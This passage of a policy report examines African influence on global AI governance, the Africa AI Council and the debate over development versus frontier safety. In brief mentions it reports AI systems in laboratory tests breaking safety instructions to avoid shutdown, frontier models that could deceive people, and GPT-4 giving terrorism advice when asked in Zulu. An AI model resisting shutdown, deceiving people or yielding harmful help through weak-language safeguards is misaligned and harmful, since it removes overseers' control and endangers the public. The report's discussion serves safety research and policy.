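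Uruguay delivered the Group of 77's statement (2026), which was the collective statement for most African governments. At the February vote on the panel, Uruguay had called on the bloc's behalf for international frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. The South Centre, a think tank set up by developing countries, similarly said in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that a handful of large economies could not decide AI governance alone.

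African institutions went into more detail. The African Observatory on Responsible AI consulted researchers, an official from Uganda's data protection office and a Meta employee, among others, and sent the UN a long list of requests. These included:

- a global fund for compute in the Global South, with particular attention to fragile states;
- "redlines" based on human rights, ideally in a global convention;
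- travel money for participants from poorer regions, and sessions in African cities;
- regional positions that states would first work out among themselves;
- public reports on whose contributions had shaped the final decisions.

The last request would do most to settle the dispute about influence, since it would show whether African proposals remain in the text after drafting. The observatory's requests are not entirely consistent. It asks the Dialogue to avoid detailed, prescriptive rules so that African states can design their own, but it also wants the UN to mandate enforceable minimum standards. A short list of firm prohibitions, with states free to set their other rules, would reconcile the two, but the Dialogue has no power to enforce prohibitions.

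Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) defended a forum without such powers. The institute compared the Dialogue to the Internet Governance Forum, an older UN meeting, and argued that the Dialogue can set the global agenda and develop norms, or shared expectations of how states should behave. In *AI Futures*, the institute urged Africans to frame the debate themselves instead of responding to agendas set elsewhere. Campaigners were angrier, and two Global South coalitions said in a joint statement published by CIPESA (2026) that AI innovation had "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development".

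The co-chairs' summary adopts much of this language. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw emerging agreement that countries need the capacity to develop and govern AI, "not access alone". They also noted calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills, but this falls well short of creating the compute fund that the observatory wanted. The next session will be in New York in May 2027, so the request for African venues will also have to wait.

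Africans did not get the leading posts in the Dialogue or on the panel. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the Dialogue, Spain and Costa Rica had steered the founding resolution, and the panel elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as its co-chairs. That month, Kagame became co-chair of the new AI for Good Global Commission, on which Africans hold eight seats, according to *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission* (Whitehead, 2026). A co-chair can usually influence an agenda more than an ordinary member, but how much the eight seats matter depends on whether governments and companies act on the commission's advice.

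### South Africa's year at the G20

In 2025 South Africa became the first African country to hold the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies that the AU had joined as a full member two years earlier. The presidency gave an African government control of the agenda, which it had lacked at the AI summits. South Africa used that control to set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation for sustainable development.

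It also promoted the AI for Africa Initiative. South Africa, UNESCO and the AU organised a conference on the initiative in September 2025, where the South Centre (2025) credited the AU with developing it. The think tank said the initiative would reinforce the AU's AI strategy and data framework and the African free-trade area's digital trade protocol. African states already have layers of digital rules, and the South Centre's main concern was that national strategies and continental agreements could conflict. Participants were also exploring an "AI for Africa Fund", which is separate from the $60 billion Africa AI Fund from Kigali.

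The United States boycotted the G20 leaders' summit in Johannesburg that November. Those who attended adopted a declaration anyway and treated AI largely as a means to development. The United States then took over the G20 presidency and said it would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit. The initiative had a better chance of lasting than the task force because the AU could continue it without the G20. However, the African Observatory on Responsible AI left it out of its list of African programmes for the Global Dialogue to build on in 2026. The omission suggests low visibility but does not prove that work has stopped.

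### The Africa AI Council

A shared position would make African votes and signatures count for more, and the Africa AI Council is the continent's main attempt at one. Smart Africa announced the council in February 2025, and the Kigali signatories endorsed it in April. Smart Africa's board, which Kagame chairs, formally established it that November. More than 400 people had applied to join, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), a press release from Smart Africa. Smart Africa, the AU Commission and the International Telecommunication Union ran the selection.

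Seven of the 15 members are ICT ministers, from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. The other eight are "independent members":

- Paulin Basinga of the Gates Foundation;
- Karim Beguir of the AI company InstaDeep;
- Yasser Shaker of the telecoms company Orange;
- Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Languages Hub;
- Akua Gyekye of Microsoft;
- Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, who also sits on the UN panel;
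- Walid Naffati of the Tunisian technology publication Tunisie Haut Débit;
- Alex Okosi of Google.

They are independent of governments, but not of the industry. Gyekye, who runs Microsoft's government affairs in Africa, represents the company to the same ministries that the council advises. Five of the eight work for organisations based outside Africa, counting InstaDeep, which began in Tunisia and is now based in London. Microsoft and Google sell cloud services that compete with the "sovereign" infrastructure the Kigali signatories promised, so both would have an interest in what the council says about "Africa-first" procurement. There is a case for including company employees, who know what data centres cost and what their firms might agree to, and the council only makes recommendations, which governments can ignore. But those recommendations would be easier to trust if company employees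 stayed out of discussions about buying from their employers.

It's also doubtful that the council can speak for Africa abroad. The declaration gives it the task of shaping "Africa's position within the global AI economy", which is not the same as negotiating global rules. The AU, which has a seat at the G20, is better placed to negotiate them.

The council has little to show for its first year. It first met in person in March 2026, at a telecoms trade fair in Barcelona. According to *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* (Wolfenden, 2026), Smart Africa's Didier Nkurikiyimfura reported progress on coordinated policy, training and partnerships, but the report mentions no specific decision. In its submission to the UN, the African Observatory on Responsible AI praised the council and called for investment in it, but also wrote that AI governance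 lacks an "institutional home" in Africa. It described a cycle in which initiatives start from nothing, run out of money and collapse.

The Kigali signatories also endorsed an African AI Scientific Panel, which would supply policymakers with evidence on AI's risks and benefits. It seems to have made less progress than the council. The press release on the council does not mention it. When the observatory asked for regional evidence on AI in 2026, it proposed that the UN panel lead the work, which suggests that the African panel was not yet running.

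### Have African governments pressed hard enough?

One reply to the complaint of under-representation is that African governments have done too little to gain influence. Nalwoga argues for more equal representation, but she gives this reply some support by citing incomplete digital policies, too little money to attend meetings regularly, and weak coordination between governments, companies and civil society.

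The reply is weak for Bletchley, where the host chose the guests. An uninvited government could have lobbied for an invitation, but it could hardly have shaped the text without attending. The reply is stronger for New Delhi. Nepal and Tajikistan endorsed that declaration and are much poorer than South Africa, which did not, so poverty can't be the whole explanation. The reply also applies at the UN, where African governments have the same right to submit proposals as other governments. Money still matters there, because a small mission in Geneva or New York may have one diplomat covering AI along with several other subjects. A common African position would save much of that work, and African governments could agree on one without outside approval.

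Better diplomacy would not give Africans a say over every rule that affects them. Okolo and Raji point to the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU regulations to spread because companies and other governments adopt them. African states have no vote on the EU's AI Act or on the internal standards of Google, Microsoft or OpenAI. They are best represented in bodies that can only advise or discuss, and have no seat where the rules that bind companies are made.

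## Development first, or frontier safety too

If African governments had more say over AI rules, they could press for development: cheaper access to AI, jobs, better public services, and protection from the AI systems already in use. They could also ask for action on the dangers of frontier AI, such as large cyberattacks, AI systems that help people make biological weapons, and loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them. At Kigali, leaders talked almost entirely about development.

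### Safety at the summit

In his speech, Kagame listed three priorities for investment: digital infrastructure, a skilled workforce and faster integration of the continent. He treated AI governance as a business problem under integration, calling on governments to harmonise their rules because the differences make it hard for entrepreneurs to expand. He gave safety one sentence, saying there was still "a lot of uncertainty" about AI, especially over privacy and safety. He spoke at more length about politics, warning that "terrible things" might happen if people involved AI too much in it. He gave no example, so he may have meant faked election videos, officials handing decisions to machines, or both. Ochieng quoted him as saying that Africa is more than "just a market", but the published text doesn't include that line. He may have said it in the panel discussion.

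The organisers claimed that AI would bring large economic benefits. According to the programme on C4IR Rwanda's summit page, AI would add $19.9 trillion to the world economy by 2030 and $2.9 trillion to Africa's, which could lift 11 million Africans out of poverty and create 500,000 jobs a year. The programme gives no source, and it is unclear whether the $2.9 trillion is a yearly gain or a total over several years.

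Neither reading is very plausible. Africa produces roughly $3 trillion a year, so a yearly gain of that size would almost double its output. Spread over five years, the gain would still be $580 billion a year, or nearly a fifth of output. The middle-range forecasts in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) put output 5–7% higher after ten years. For Africa, 7% would be about $210 billion a year.

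The organisers' figures also put Africa's share of the global gain at 15%, whereas in late 2024 the World Bank's *From the margins to the center* described the expected share as a "tiny fraction". The $2.9 trillion comes to about $264,000 for each person who would escape poverty, so most of the money would have to go to other people.

Safety had its own session, where Jennifer Louie, a trust and safety expert at UNDP, called for collective action to close the "AI equity gap". Ochieng's short account mentions anticipating problems and adapting to local conditions, but not frontier models. Another session was on "frontier technologies", by which the organisers meant quantum computing, biotechnology and robotics, presented as sources of growth.

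The declaration does not mention frontier models, loss of control or biological weapons. In the copy that AI Expo Africa published, the word "safe" appears once, in a description of the economy that the $60 billion fund would create. In the main clause on safeguards, the signatories called for measures to "prevent harm" and protect privacy, transparency and explainability, with priority for human dignity, rights and the environment. "Prevent harm" could cover anything from a biased loan decision to a pandemic, and the signatories did not say who should provide the safeguards. They also endorsed research into AI's risks and promised to teach the public about those risks.

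### The case for putting development first

The argument for this emphasis has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Poverty and exclusion from technology harm Africans now, while the worst frontier risks have not yet happened.
2. No African state hosts a frontier developer, so none can inspect or stop one at home.
3. Money is scarce, and so are officials who understand AI.
4. African governments should therefore work on access, services and the harms of systems already in use, and leave frontier risks to the countries where the developers are.

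Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, took a similar view at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), he accepted that some scientists should study rogue AI, but said the existential threats to Africa were the immediate threats to democracy, social harmony and human agency. Okolo, on the same panel, argued that hospitals, paid teachers and reliable electricity would solve many problems better than AI.

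The scarcity of money and expertise is the hardest of these premises to answer. A ministry with two AI specialists cannot do everything, though it could share the work with neighbouring countries. Africa has no frontier developers, so its governments have little control over the models, but the models could still hurt Africans. If anything, a country has more reason to prepare for a danger it cannot stop at its source.

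Jobs are also hard to place on one side of the argument, because the progress of frontier models was itself a development question for a summit about Africa's workforce. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, by Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), cites an industry estimate of almost two million digital workers in Kenya. Many English-speaking African countries have sought outsourced office work, and AI agents are becoming able to do customer service and data analysis. The United Nations panel cites a scenario in which full automation raises output roughly tenfold while real wages fall sharply.

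### Model risks and deployment risks

In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) made a more precise objection to the focus on frontier models. Liz Orembo, who works at Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, argued that international bodies measure model risks but overlook deployment risks. Model risks come from what a model can do, such as deceiving users or helping someone build a weapon. She called these "legitimate concerns". Deployment risks come from where and how people use a model, as when a credit-scoring system shuts out informal workers.

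A translation tool in a northern Ethiopian hospital could pass the usual frontier tests, which check whether a model helps with weapons, deceives its evaluators or can mount a serious cyberattack, and still misinform patients about their treatment. The UN panel cites a Tigrinya mistranslation of "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" that changed "antibiotics" to "insecticides". It also cites mistranslations that turned smallpox into syphilis and gonorrhoea into diabetes.

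The model in this example passed the tests, but nobody tested it in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak. The doctor cannot read the output, and if the hospital has no way to report errors, the next patient may get the same message. An African health agency could catch the mistake now with a few Tigrinya-speaking clinicians and a list of common medical sentences, without a data centre or special access to the model. The UN panel similarly concluded that evaluators must test the whole deployed system, including its users and surroundings.

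Orembo also pointed out that many safety rules depend on working courts, strong regulators and a free press. A company's transparency report, for example, protects people only if somebody can act on it.

The AU's Continental AI Strategy divides risks into four categories. The Tigrinya error would fall under system-level risks and the loss of call-centre jobs under structural ones. The other two categories cover the environment and African values, and there is no separate category for deliberate misuse or loss of control. Still, the AU went further on safety than the Kigali signatories. As Segun and colleagues note, the strategy calls on governments to develop rules for the "safety and security challenges" of advanced AI. It also proposes a yearly conference on AI safety and an expert group on peace and security.

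Language blurs the distinction between model risks and deployment risks. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when asked in Zulu. The dangerous knowledge was in the model, but its safeguards were weaker in a language with little training data. Testing in African languages would therefore help with both kinds of risk.

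### The case for preparing now

In a brief written for the Brookings Institution a month after the summit, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo repeated the $2.9 trillion forecast but argued that advanced AI might hit Africa hardest. Security threats do most harm to those who are least prepared, and AI can make criminals more effective. Competition may push the leading AI countries to neglect safeguards. African governments outside the main safety forums also miss warnings that other states will not volunteer. They thought that advanced AI could cause devastation, "or even human extinction", long before its promised benefits arrived.

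Africa's low adoption of AI is a reason to doubt that the continent would fare worst. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu et al., 2026) treats risk as a combination of a hazard, a vulnerability and exposure to the hazard. A country whose banks and hospitals hardly use AI has little exposure to its malfunctions. But it would still be exposed to an engineered disease or a cyberattack from abroad, and AI use in Africa is growing.

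Ireri and colleagues also show how the choice of threshold can hide African losses. Anthropic and OpenAI define catastrophic or severe harm as thousands of deaths (or, for OpenAI, grave injuries) or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Rwanda's GDP is about $14 billion, so an AI failure could wipe out a year's output without reaching the companies' financial threshold. Ireri and colleagues instead propose a threshold of 5% of a country's GDP, or about $700 million for Rwanda.

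They were less persuaded that loss of control needs a separate explanation for Africa. They concluded that unfamiliar conditions there are more likely to expose flaws a model has everywhere than to create new ones. This supports a division of labour in which African researchers concentrate on local infrastructure and languages and use other countries' work on controlling AI.

Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo wanted the Africa AI Council to first convene a temporary working group of existing African experts, who would draft a common position and represent the council abroad. The council would then set up a permanent task force to check that AI models in use met safety standards. They preferred a regional body because national governance plans often take 12 to 24 months or longer, and few countries have enough specialists.

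In August 2025, Segun and colleagues cited the Global Index on Responsible AI as evidence of how little African governments were doing on AI safety. Of the 41 countries on the continent that the index assessed, only 11 (26.8%) showed any activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Work by non-state groups counted, so the number of active governments may have been even lower. The index is good evidence of a low starting point but poor evidence of what governments are doing now, because it covers November 2021 to November 2023, before the AU strategy and the Kigali summit. It also measures a much broader subject than frontier safety.

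Their plan has five parts:

- AI policy based on human rights, with particular protection for the most vulnerable;
- an African AI Safety Institute to test models and study risks in the region;
- public education about AI;
- an early-warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages;
- an annual AU forum on AI safety and security, with a mandate of at least ten years.

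The early-warning system is the riskiest of these. It would scan social media, messaging and radio for malicious content and alert the authorities and others. Yet Segun and colleagues themselves note that many African leaders have a poor record of tolerating opposition. Without independent control, a government could use the system to find its critics.

Some African developers share the concern about severe misuse. At a webinar that September, Darlington Akogo, who had welcomed progress on compute at Kigali, described prompting an AI agent called Moremi Bio to design toxic substances without safety guardrails, according to Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety*. "I don't think we are taking this seriously enough", he said. Designing a substance is only one step towards a weapon, and the UN panel says the extent of this risk remains poorly understood.

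A small group of researchers wrote much of this literature. Abungu co-wrote all three papers discussed here, and Okolo, Wiaterek, Jonathan Shock and Stephanie Kasaon each worked on two. One of Segun's co-authors was at Qhala, the company that helped prepare the declaration, although according to their paper the declaration "mentioned little" about AI safety. Their position is a serious African one, but it is more common among researchers than among governments.

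### What exists, and what "exclusion" means

The proposed institute had not been set up by July 2026, when Orembo called for a regional one under the AU. The Africa AI Council does not seem to have created the task force either. The AU has appointed an advisory group on AI, peace and security, which covers part of what it promised in its strategy.

The nearest thing to a safety institute is the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security at the University of Cape Town, which the university and the Global Center on AI Governance launched on 28 September 2025 (Julius, 2025, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*). Several of Ireri's co-authors work there. The hub belongs to a network of African laboratories under a programme of Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC, *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI*). It can do research and train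 people, but it has no power to stop a hospital from using an unsafe system.

In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, governments compare their work on testing advanced models. Kenya took part in the network's launch in November 2024, represented by Thigo, and was its only African member when Segun and colleagues wrote. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo's complaint of Africa's "exclusion" from the network was therefore wrong if taken literally. However, Kenya was the only member that Segun and colleagues listed without a safety institute, so it could join the discussion but had no institute's test results to share.

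African countries that joined the network would not automatically gain access to unreleased models, because access depends on voluntary agreements between the institutes and the companies. Orembo held the governments outside the network partly responsible, saying they "deny themselves" a chance to shape the safety agenda. Africa is better described as badly under-represented than as excluded. Joining would help most if governments also built the capacity to run tests.

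### AI as a cure-all, and the distance to general AI

Okolo wanted more preparation for AI's dangers, but she also thought people at Kigali were overselling its benefits. At a session sponsored by Google, Sand Technologies and the African Leadership University, she came across a report's claim that AI was "the Only Way" to transform critical sectors in sub-Saharan Africa. In her article of 1 August 2025, Okolo called this technosolutionism, the belief that technology can solve social problems. She noted that technology companies have an incentive to encourage it, since African governments are probably their largest potential market on the continent. She still thought the enthusiasm might do some good, because investment in electricity, internet access and education for the sake of AI would be useful even if AI fell short of expectations.

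She also objected to a comment at the summit that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or surpass people across a wide range of tasks, would arrive by the end of 2025. That August, she considered AI systems "quite far from being generally intelligent". The prediction was wrong, but her estimate has also held up poorly. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, according to the UN panel. The panel also cites a finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. It says developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, which some forecasters expect to speed up progress further.

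Another of Okolo's points has held up better. She doubted that a system deserved to be called general if it worked poorly in most languages, and the UN panel reports that the gap between dominant and under-represented languages is not narrowing. Models are becoming much more capable even though they remain weak in African languages, which undermines the premise that frontier risks are distant. If a safety body takes two years to build, governments that wait for clear proof of danger may start building one too late.

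### The UN panel and the Geneva session

The UN panel treated frontier and deployment risks as parts of the same problem. It found that countries of the Global South are disproportionately exposed because they rely on foreign software, have little capacity to respond and lack local data. It also found that there are no reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. When the United Nations (2026) released the findings on 1 July, Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

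The panel acknowledged that most research on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking settings, so its finding about the Global South seems to rest more on what is known about weak institutions than on measured harm. More testing in Africa would help show whether the finding is right, and the panel suggested national and regional safety institutes as one way to build the capacity for it. It also gave the East African example of an AI-powered scam that uses mobile money and local languages, which foreign tests might miss.

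Governments discussed safety at the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 7 July. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* gives the session's official title as "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI: interoperability and compatibility of approaches". According to Orembo, scientists warned that frontier models could deceive people, while most governments from the Global South talked about power and capacity. South Africa demanded frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries. Pakistan's delegate objected that a small group of countries and companies was writing the standards.

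Orembo complained that delegates discussed how to make national rules compatible before agreeing on what safety meant. Compatible rules could spare companies repeated tests and let governments share results. But governments would still miss the Tigrinya mistranslation unless at least one country tested the system in Tigrinya.
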